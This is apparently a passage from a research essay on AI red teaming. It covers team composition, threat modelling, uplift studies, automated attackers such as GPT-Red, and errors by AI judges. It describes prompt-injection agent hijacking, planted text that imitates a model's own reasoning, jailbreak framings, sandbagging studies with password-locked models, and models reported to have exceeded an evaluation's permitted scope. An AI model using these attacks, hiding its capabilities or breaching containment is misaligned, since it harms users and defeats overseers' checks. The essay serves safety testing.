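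*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes a wider scope. It distinguishes testing a model from testing the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the start, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For Ofcom's imaginary children's service, that would mean asking whether it needed a chatbot before anyone built one. Later, the team would check whether the training data left people out, whether staff could undo a faulty update, and whether staff had begun to ignore alarms because so many were false. When the company retired the system, the team would check what happened to users' data.

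A team that tests only the model could wrongly conclude that a product is ready because the model passed, even if nobody would notice when its performance declined. But a team responsible for everything from the business case to the deletion of backups might do none of it thoroughly. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Neither paper tested its proposal by comparing teams.

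### Joint tests with governments

Some practical evidence comes from two government bodies that combined these skills. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and use outside services such as Google Drive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had early access, which helped it understand the product's structure. It later tested the released version.

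According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two conventional security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which NIST describes as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

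A security specialist working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and an AI specialist working alone might not have found them. The CAISI team depended on both kinds of knowledge, just as the engineer and nurse could document a dangerous dose only by working together. But nobody gave the same product to teams with only one of those skills, so the case shows how the combination can help but not how often it is necessary.

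UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, with a team that knew both AI red teaming and biosecurity. OpenAI gave the team helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. It also turned off some safeguards so the team could test others separately, and disabled its system for banning accounts. The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. It found that parts of the product let harmful material in or out without triggering any moderation, a fault it could not have found by testing the model alone.

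OpenAI acknowledges that some of these failures would have been much harder to find without the special access. Towards the end, the team needed sophisticated techniques to defeat all the safeguards, and its work on those techniques set off many warnings that would probably have led to a ban in normal conditions. A reader who knew only that the team had succeeded might overestimate the danger from ordinary users. A team with this kind of access can show a developer which layer to strengthen, but the developer needs a separate test under normal conditions to learn how exposed the product is.

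These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and the team's expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, but refers readers to the companies for the results.

Testers must also understand the system they build for the test. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its models and another developer's had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, which was run in simulated networks meant to be controlled. Even a team that understands a model's capabilities may wrongly assume that its experiment is contained if it doesn't know what the model can reach.

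### Limits that training and access do not remove

A red team can overcome much of its ignorance by repeating prompts, learning to use tools, reading the developer's documentation and asking for the right version of the model. But Taylor and colleagues showed that a skilled team with generous access can still fail. They studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities. One group of researchers trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't have this weakness but showed distracting behaviors, such as overusing double negatives.

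A second group of three or four researchers had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by prompting them, reading their answers and examining their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

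The extra access did help, because after training on a single correct example of a task, both sandbagging models performed that task at full strength. But the same training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. In a post about the paper, also called *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the researchers concede that their sandbagging models were probably too similar to innocent models whose full abilities testers had failed to bring out.

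A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is may not need to know which explanation is right. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term way to remove sandbagging. But it revealed the hidden ability only when the examples came from the same task, so a team has to know in advance which ability to look for. The team also needs correct answers to train the model on, which may not exist for open-ended research.

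In the experiment, a single team tested models that researchers had trained to underperform. A model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, for example if it wrote out its reasons, or harder if it adapted to the investigation.

There is no dependable way to keep a model from recognizing tests either. A team can make its tests more like ordinary use, but it can't confirm that the model no longer tells the two apart. Failures are also hard to explain because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, researchers still understand models mainly from their inputs and outputs, despite some progress in interpretability.

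A team also can't tell in advance how hard a flaw will be to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers knew each model's type because they had trained it, but they don't know which type future models will most resemble.

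## Knowing how malicious actors work

A skilled tester can often get an alarming answer out of a model, but the red team still has to decide whether that answer would help anyone do harm. This depends on who is asking, because a trained chemist may already know everything in the answer and a novice may be unable to follow it. Somebody on the team therefore has to know what malicious actors want, what they can already do and what obstacles they face.

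### From a threat model to a test

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit research group, recommends that teams use a threat model to trace each broad risk to particular actors, capabilities and vulnerabilities, and that they update the threat model regularly (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*).

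Each detail the team records about the actor determines part of the test. The actor's goal determines what counts as success, and the actor's skills determine who should play the part and how cleverly they may word their prompts. The actor's budget limits the models, tools and computing time they may use, and the actor's patience determines how many attempts they make and over how many weeks. The team decides which model behaviour to measure by identifying the bottleneck, the step that currently stops or slows the actor. A team that doesn't identify the bottleneck may end up testing only whether the model will discuss the subject.

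In an invented example, a gang of four advertises flats it does not own and collects deposits from people moving from abroad. It wants money, has no technical skills, can spend a few hundred pounds a month and is willing to continue for years. Its bottleneck is conversation, because every prospective tenant asks questions for several days and the gang members speak only one language well.

A red teamer who knows little about fraud might ask the model for a plan to cheat tenants and, after some role play, get a long document in the voice of a criminal mastermind. It would look striking in a report, but a gang that runs rental scams would learn nothing from it. Another tester might ask for a polite reply in Portuguese to a tenant who wants to know whether the building allows cats. That reply would help the gang, but no reviewer would flag it because any honest letting agent might ask for the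 same thing.

Some simple arithmetic shows why:

victims per week = gang members × conversations per member × share of conversations that end in payment

Suppose each of the gang's four members can manage 20 conversations a week and one in 100 ends in payment. The gang then cheats an average of 0.8 people a week. If the model made the gang's messages 10% more effective, the figure would rise to 0.88. If it let each member manage 100 conversations a week, the figure would rise to 4, even if the messages were no more convincing.

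The red team should therefore measure how many conversations one person can keep up. It could ask some volunteers to play the gang using the model and others to play it using translation software and saved replies, which the gang could already use without the model. Paid participants who know about the exercise could play the tenants. The threat model also changes which safeguard the team should examine. Training the model to refuse is little use when no single message is objectionable, so the developer would have to detect a pattern across the whole account.

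Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) at Meta took a different approach to a related crime, spear-phishing, in which a criminal writes to a chosen person to trick them into compromising their security. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, they had language models attempt this in conversations with victims played by another language model. Human graders scored the attackers' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 in a sample of the conversations. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90 and Meta's Llama 3 405B 2.62. These scores measure how convincing a model was within a conversation, so a team whose threat model is the rental gang could learn little from them. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that real people may not behave like the simulated victims.

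### Where knowledge of attackers comes from

The rental example works only if someone knows that conversation is the bottleneck. A red team can learn such things from several kinds of sources, and each covers some attackers better than others.

Incident reports record attacks that hurt someone, but only those that were noticed and reported. Fraud victims may keep quiet out of embarrassment, and companies may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Rare harms also leave few records. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 (about 0.02%) used a biological weapon. The median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. This is good evidence that such attacks have been hard to carry out, but it can't show how many would succeed if a new tool removed the main difficulty.

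Threat intelligence companies follow criminal and state-backed groups over time, so they can describe habits as well as single attacks. They see their own customers' networks most clearly and sell protection against the threats they describe. Their work may also be getting harder. According to analysts interviewed in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it difficult to recognise a group by its tools.

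Police officers and bank fraud investigators can read seized messages, follow payments and question suspects, so they are often the best people to ask about motives and bottlenecks. But they learn most about the criminals they catch, who may be less careful than the rest. A former fraudster or hacker can explain which parts of the work are tedious and why people gave up on schemes that never became incidents. That knowledge goes out of date, though, and former offenders may exaggerate their own skill or assume that everyone worked as they did.

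Classified sources can reveal plans that nobody has carried out yet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combines classified sources with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, according to *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Readers outside government cannot check the classified material, and intelligence agencies have more reason to watch hostile states than people who steal deposits. Ee and colleagues suggest that developers work with government agencies when a test needs classified expertise. Mouton and colleagues studied biological attacks without using classified information or people with security clearances.

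Sources, like testers, add the most when they miss different things. A team that already has reports from three intelligence companies might learn more from an afternoon with a fraud investigator than from a fourth report.

### What attackers did in late 2026

Red teams can check their assumptions against a recent account from the NCSC. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using programs, originally written for red teams, that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. They ran these programs on cheap open models or on models they accessed by buying from illegal resellers.

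None of the weaknesses was new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thought the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents had an advantage because they worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run.

The attackers did not need to be good at writing prompts either. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, described at a conference an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one, and the agent found and used a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui also said that the older models many groups use have safeguards that are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets stuck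 can start a new session and try again (Johnson quotes the talk at length).

Several plausible tests would have missed this threat. A team that asked only whether a model could discover a new kind of weakness might have found nothing, because the danger came from the time and money that attackers saved on old ones. If only experts had written the prompts, the team would not have learned how much a one-line request can accomplish when the model runs inside good software. A team that stopped at the first refusal would have been much less persistent than Loui's attackers. Illegal resellers also matter, because banning an account may do little to stop a customer who can buy access to another.

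Because attackers can also use cheap open models, a developer that wants to learn how much risk its own model adds has to compare an attacker who has that model with one who has the free alternatives.

The NCSC's account also has biases. The agency describes these attacks as noisy and easy to detect, but victims are most likely to notice and report noisy attacks, so quieter groups could be missing from the record. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritize stealth. Loui's examples are similarly limited to groups that CrowdStrike can see.

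The threat was also changing quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November companies were finding many more software vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the increase in attacks, and in December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A threat model from the summer could therefore be badly wrong about cost and speed by the end of the year. Attackers' aims seem more stable. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. A red team could reasonably keep its description of attackers' aims for longer than its estimates of their costs and speed.

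### Simulating capable attackers, and when not to

Ee and colleagues argue that NIST should recommend adversary simulation for the most serious kinds of misuse. In this exercise, a group of skilled people pursues a malicious goal with the resources, motivation and persistence of a real actor, often for weeks or months.

They argue that a simulation requires evaluators to show that a model's dangerous behaviour would give the actor a practical advantage, and helps them estimate its size. Simulations can also take much longer than other exercises. Participants at the 2023 DEF CON contest had 50 minutes for up to 21 tasks, and OpenAI's outside experts spent between 10 and 40 hours testing GPT-4. In RAND's biological study, each participant had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. A long exercise gives people time to abandon a bad plan, check what the model told them and come back with better questions,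 as a determined attacker would.

Ee and colleagues also recommend a control group without the AI system, to show what the same people could do anyway. They accept that all this is expensive, and suggest reserving adversary simulation for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic, since it may not be worth the money for smaller or accidental harms.

An organiser who applies this advice too broadly can make the opposite mistake of testing only with elite attackers when the concern is novices. Elite testers can make a model look too safe, because they gain little from it when they already know what it would teach a beginner. They can also make it look too dangerous if readers forget that the testers had special access, such as UK AISI's team had when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. The EU's code of practice asks developers to match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors they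 are worried about, who for some threats are beginners.

Even a team with the right people can imitate the wrong attacker because of its software. CSET argues that a red-teaming tool has a built-in threat model, since its designers decided which formats it accepts, which data it uses, what it automates and who can operate it. For example, one kind of tool checks whether hidden instructions can trick a company's AI assistant into emailing confidential data to an outsider. It would be little help in judging whether the same assistant might destroy the company's digital infrastructure while working for an honest employee.

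A CSET researcher examined 23 tools, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. Some came with a fixed set of prompts and were convenient but hard to adapt. Others, such as UK AISI's Inspect, let a team build its own test but required it to supply prompts and write code. The people who know most about attackers, such as fraud investigators, may have to accept the threat model a toolmaker chose if they can't program.

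More than half of the 18 used an AI system to judge the answers, and the researcher found none that explicitly provided for human judges. In the rental example, an AI judge checking for harmful text would probably flag the mastermind's plan but not the reply about cats. The 23 tools came from contacts in the red-teaming community, not a random sample, but any team can ask what sort of attacker the designers of its tools had in mind.

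### Volunteers in the attacker's place

In an uplift study of misuse, the participants stand in for malicious actors. The results apply to real actors only to the extent that the participants resemble them in skill, patience and motivation.

For their 2024 study, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security and half had technical backgrounds in other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge using ordinary search engines, then an hour on another of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

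Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes on each, and one commented that the AI was "as bad as I am". None of these differences was statistically significant, because success varied so much between people. No novice finished all the phases of either challenge.

The novices' gain could have been real but too small for the study to detect. It could also have come from practice, since everyone did the challenge without the model first. Having half the group start with the model would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the model. Other factors would have reduced the gain, including volunteers' reluctance to interrupt the model's long answers while observers were watching. The "novices" were technically trained employees of a large software company, so they may not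 resemble a teenager or a fraudster trying to hack for the first time. An hour is also too short to show what persistence can achieve.

Mouton and colleagues varied skills differently in their study at RAND. In 2023, they had groups of three researchers play attackers planning to use a biological weapon. The four scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. Each of the twelve standard groups was meant to have a strategist, someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of language models. Four had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots.

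Four biology experts and four security experts scored the written plans from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a plan that was very weak in either area could not score well. One group scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

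On average, the groups with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. No group produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

Three extra groups with different skills worked on one of the four scenarios. The table compares them with the standard groups given the same scenario.

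| Group's experience | Chatbot | Score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | None | 3.57 |
| Standard mix | A | 2.37 |
| Standard mix | B | 3.24 |
| Operations, but little biology or AI | A | 2.12 |
| Operations, but little biology or AI | B | 1.25 |
| Language models, but no biology or operations | B | 5.24 |

These scores differ by up to four points, and Mouton and colleagues conclude that a group's make-up appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. That is plausible, but there were only one or two groups of each kind, so the differences could also reflect how hard particular people worked.

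The top-scoring group earned its biological score mainly by reading the published research carefully, and it did not rely on the chatbot for the central tactics of its plan. RAND had added the group after noticing that others struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals, but the chat logs and discussions with the group showed that its skill at jailbreaking had not influenced its performance.

The lead itself is also doubtful. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the score as almost double that of the corresponding groups. This is true of the average for the two standard groups with chatbots, but the group with only the internet scored much closer to the top group. The top group worked to a later schedule, so only four experts judged its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion. That discussion lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.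 A similar reduction would have put the top group behind the best standard group, which scored 5.11 in another scenario.

Skill with the model may still have affected how useful it was to the other groups. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users went back to searching the web. Chatbot B refused less often, but users lost time getting it to answer and checking its answers. One group using it said they had been getting the information they needed, but they received the lowest score of the 12 standard groups. Participants' impressions are therefore poor evidence of uplift.

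RAND did not give any of the inexperienced groups the internet alone, so their low scores cannot show whether the chatbots helped them. Someone worried about novices would most want to know that. The participants also played attackers imperfectly. One group without a chatbot spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario's premise, and its weak performance may have made the chatbots look better by comparison. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have known too little to imitate real attackers, in which case the study could have found no effect whatever the chatbots could do.

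Later trials had better comparisons and stronger models, and their results depended on the task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

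The two results are compatible if a model can supply missing information more easily than practical skill. A model might help a novice a lot if their main obstacle is planning, but much less if it is laboratory technique. Both trials used models from 2025, so neither measures what current models could add at either step.

### How financial regulators divide the work

Financial regulators have a similar problem with conventional hacking, because testers who choose which attacker to imitate may choose one whose methods they already know. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms selected by their regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers attack the firm's live systems using the methods of real attackers who pose a threat to it.

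In this process, one group of specialists describes the attacker and another carries out the attack. A threat intelligence provider works out who might target the firm, why and how, and proposes scenarios. The testers then turn the chosen scenarios into a plan and carry it out. A firm may use its own staff as testers if its regulator approves, but the intelligence must then come from outside. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Detailed rules from 2025 require the active part of the test to last at least 12 weeks, long enough to imitate a patient intruder.

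An AI developer could divide the work the same way to test for the rental fraud. An investigator would describe the gang and its bottleneck, and a separate team would design and run the test. The investigator could then check whether the team had imitated the gang or had gone back to asking the model for criminal master plans.

The method would be harder to apply to a foundation model as a whole. A bank's intelligence provider can study attacks on similar banks and knows which systems the attackers want to reach. A general-purpose model has no short list of likely attackers, and for biological weapons, very few past attacks are on record. The EU's tests also check whether a capable intruder could get in, so a developer worried about novices would still need an uplift study with a control group.

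## AI systems as members of the red team

AI systems can now do much of the work of turning an investigator's knowledge of, for example, a rental gang into attacks on a model. This work includes writing hundreds of messages in the gang's voice, trying them on the model, reading the replies and changing what failed. In a typical automated red team, a person gives an attacker model a goal, such as getting a customer service chatbot to reveal somebody's address. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer against a description of failure. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to write its next prompt, and repeats this until an attack works or it runs out of tries.

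The attacker model replaces a tester's skill at wording requests and getting past refusals, and the automated loop replaces the tester's patience to keep trying. The judge model replaces the reviewer, such as a physician or a native speaker, who decides whether an answer is harmful. AI models can also suggest specific goals, but a person usually still decides what the test is about and what counts as failure, and a mistake in either decision affects every attack that follows.

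OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work, but the company's latest automated attacker is much better.

### Training an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained mainly to find prompt injections. These are planted instructions, like the ones CAISI used to hijack ChatGPT Agent.

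In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 by self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models improve by competing. Each round begins with an ordinary task (such as a web search), a place where the attacker may insert text (such as one search result) and a harmful goal (such as sending private data to an outsider). The attacker, GPT-Red, drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It earns a reward if its final version works, but nothing if it has changed something a real attacker could not control. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

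An attacker trained against a single defender often learned only a narrow set of attacks. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, it found attacks suited to each one that did not always work on the others. The variety of attacks an automated attacker can find therefore depends on the models it has practised against, much as a human tester's depends on experience.

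OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make one of 13 models do something harmful, usually without revealing it to the user.

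OpenAI's 13% figure for humans probably understates what the crowd achieved. Contestants found at least one working attack in 35% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest share for any model. No more than 8.5% of individual attempts succeeded against any model. OpenAI's figure lies between the two, so it doesn't seem to be either the share of scenarios the crowd broke or its success rate per attempt, although OpenAI used its own copy of the contest and may have included different scenarios. A developer considering replacing a crowd would want to know the share of scenarios the crowd broke.

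Some of the contestants also had little experience, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. GPT-5.1 was added late and received the fewest attempts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-Red would do against the best human testers with plenty of time.

GPT-Red's lead comes partly from testing its attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which didn't have GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still. Human contestants could also test attacks before submitting them, but people get tired, so a program can keep testing for longer.

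Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The contest could not test this, because its organisers had already chosen the scenario, the place for the planted text and the harmful action. Contestants and GPT-Red only had to find wording that made the attack succeed.

GPT-Red can be inventive within those limits. An early version found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the target's own written reasoning and the target then follows the attacker's plan as if it were its own. This worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Human contestants also thought of the idea, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified, at 4.3%. The two rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure how much better GPT-Red was at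 using the attack.

GPT-Red also did well outside the contest. After receiving a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it practised on a simulation and then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. People again chose the goals. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns and requests for forbidden content, so a team that relied on it alone would be weaker in those areas.

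### Simulated identities

Giving an automated attacker a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, can widen the range of its attacks. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite up to 150 harmful requests from a persona's point of view. They wrote four personas themselves and had GPT-4o generate others to suit each request. The table shows averages across six target models. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

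| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and skills make attacks more successful, while details of age, work and family make them more varied. But the historical revisionist persona may have succeeded simply because it moved harmful requests into the past, which is a known way around refusals. Many of the successful prompts written without a persona also had historical settings. The persona may therefore have led GPT-4o to use this technique more often, rather than to see the task as a different person would.

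The variety score has a weakness similar to that of Hong and Page's measure of diversity. Two prompts can share no words and still exploit the same flaw, so a higher score may not mean better coverage.

The researchers also built a tool in which people could write personas and edit the resulting prompts, and 11 industry practitioners tried it. All of them were surprised by prompts the tool generated from their personas. One had described a product designer, and the tool produced a prompt that worked on the target. The prompt was a request for a speech undermining the needs of disabled people so that the designer could spend less time on accessibility.

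Practitioners who edited the generated prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (r = −0.68). The practitioner who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successful attacks. With 11 people these correlations are only suggestive, but they fit the practitioners' description of the tool as a source of ideas to work on. The study can't show whether personas helped more than other methods, because everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two alternatives.

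Two practitioners saw the tool as a cheap alternative when no human testers are available, but participants broadly agreed that it should not replace people. One observed that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. This is a serious weakness in a test for prejudice, because the language model builds a persona from what it already associates with the group and may leave out the indirect insults that someone with lived experience would recognise. Deng and colleagues accept that personas can be stereotypical. For high-stakes subjects, they recommend that someone from the community review each persona or help write it.

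Personas may still make the work easier on testers. Participants were more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote about a fictional character than when they wrote as themselves. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The researchers did not measure distress, however, and the distance that protects testers may also make their prompts less realistic.

### When the judge is wrong

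A person can check a few successful attacks by reading them, but an automated red team may produce thousands, so what it reports depends on the judge. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes how a lenient judge drops real failures without anyone noticing, while a strict one inflates their number.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to build an attacker that could pursue any goal a person described in ordinary language. A large model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking guide for the judge. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to write the attacks. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on new ones.

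The difference between 85% and 29% partly reflects the scoring. An AI judge with a marking guide scored the familiar goals, while simple programs that look for telltale patterns scored the new ones. Such a program can miss harm that takes an unexpected form or count a refusal as a success. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human judges, but deciding whether the answers were harmful required specialised expertise. The flaws that interest them include invisible characters that interfere with a programmer's terminal, which an ordinary reviewer would not see.

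The attacker scored zero on some new goals, both before and after training, because the automatic prompt-writing step had changed the goal, so the attacker was pursuing one thing while the program checked for another. Someone who saw only the score could easily conclude the target was safe. A specialist who read the rewritten goal before the run would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

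False successes are just as much of a problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 answers that four open models gave under attack and that one AI judge had marked as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper gives its percentages the wrong way round, so this figure comes from its counts.) Four other AI judges did little better than chance on average when tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this collection. The first judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in it, so these four would probably do better on a random sample of replies.

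Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker that makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. One method in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request. Another used a judge's scores to improve its attacks, which can reward prompts that fool the judge. Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem in a test where the target was told not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation.

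*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of the answers it flags as harmful that really are harmful. If the reported rate is 50% and the precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 20%. This correction does not account for harmful answers the judge missed. To estimate those, people have to read a sample of the answers it passed. The study did not do this because most of those answers would have been plain refusals.

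Human labels don't settle the matter either. The labellers in that study judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so they could count a useless recipe for a weapon as harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that most practitioners trusted human judgement more than automatic scoring but had no common standard for choosing the people who judged. Some hired crowdworkers, and others asked students or colleagues. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, a workshop organised by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), lists methods for aligning automated work with human expertise among the things the field needs to build.

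### Attacking a stronger model

Human testers may also find models harder to attack as the models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using four methods based on human tactics such as role play and gradual persuasion. They first removed the attacker models' tendency to refuse. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

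They fitted a curve using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × (log-odds of attacker's exam score − log-odds of target's exam score) − 0.79

For their forecast about people, they assumed a human red teamer who would score 89.8%. The equation then gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
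| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The study did not test humans, so this forecast is based on how AI attackers behaved. It also uses an exam score to measure attacking skill. Human testers learn from one attack to the next and can apply a discovery to a new problem, which the four methods did not capture well. Panfilov and colleagues warn that specially trained attackers might not fit the curve. GPT-Red may be an example, since training made it a much better attacker than GPT-5.5, the model it started from.

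The success rates may be too high. Panfilov's team counted a request as successful if any of up to 25 tries worked, and scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier, one of the four judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

The public contest gives weaker support for the forecast. Dziemian and colleagues found only a slight tendency for more capable models to resist human attacks better, which could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Thirteen models may be too few to reveal a real trend, but the results suggest that a developer's safety training matters a great deal. Panfilov's own results include four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted.

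Practising on a weak model may not prepare a human team for a strong one. None of the contest's selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

Human testers can also use AI attackers. If they do, the curve mainly predicts a decline in one job, which is talking a model into misbehaving without help. It doesn't predict that people will get worse at noticing that a product gives an agent too much access, or that nobody has tested it in Basque. In Panfilov's results, attack success correlated more strongly with the attacking model's exam scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with its scores in science and engineering. If the same is true of people, a psychologist might add more than another engineer to a team that directs AI attackers, although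 a correlation among AI models is weak evidence for that.

### Which human skills matter more now

Automation has made it much easier to rewrite a prompt a thousand ways, try known jailbreaks and keep going after a refusal. So a red team needs fewer people who mainly do one of these tasks, at least for well-defined goals such as getting an agent to leak a file.

The people who define the goals matter more, because a mistake in scope can now misdirect thousands of attacks instead of one tester's afternoon of work. Whoever writes the instructions also matters more, as Feffer and colleagues' experiment and the distorted goals in Padmakumar's study suggest. Experts who can judge unfamiliar harms become more valuable too, because the machines produce far more answers and a person still has to judge the ones that no marking guide covers. A virologist's time is probably better spent writing the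 guide and reading doubtful answers than inventing role plays.

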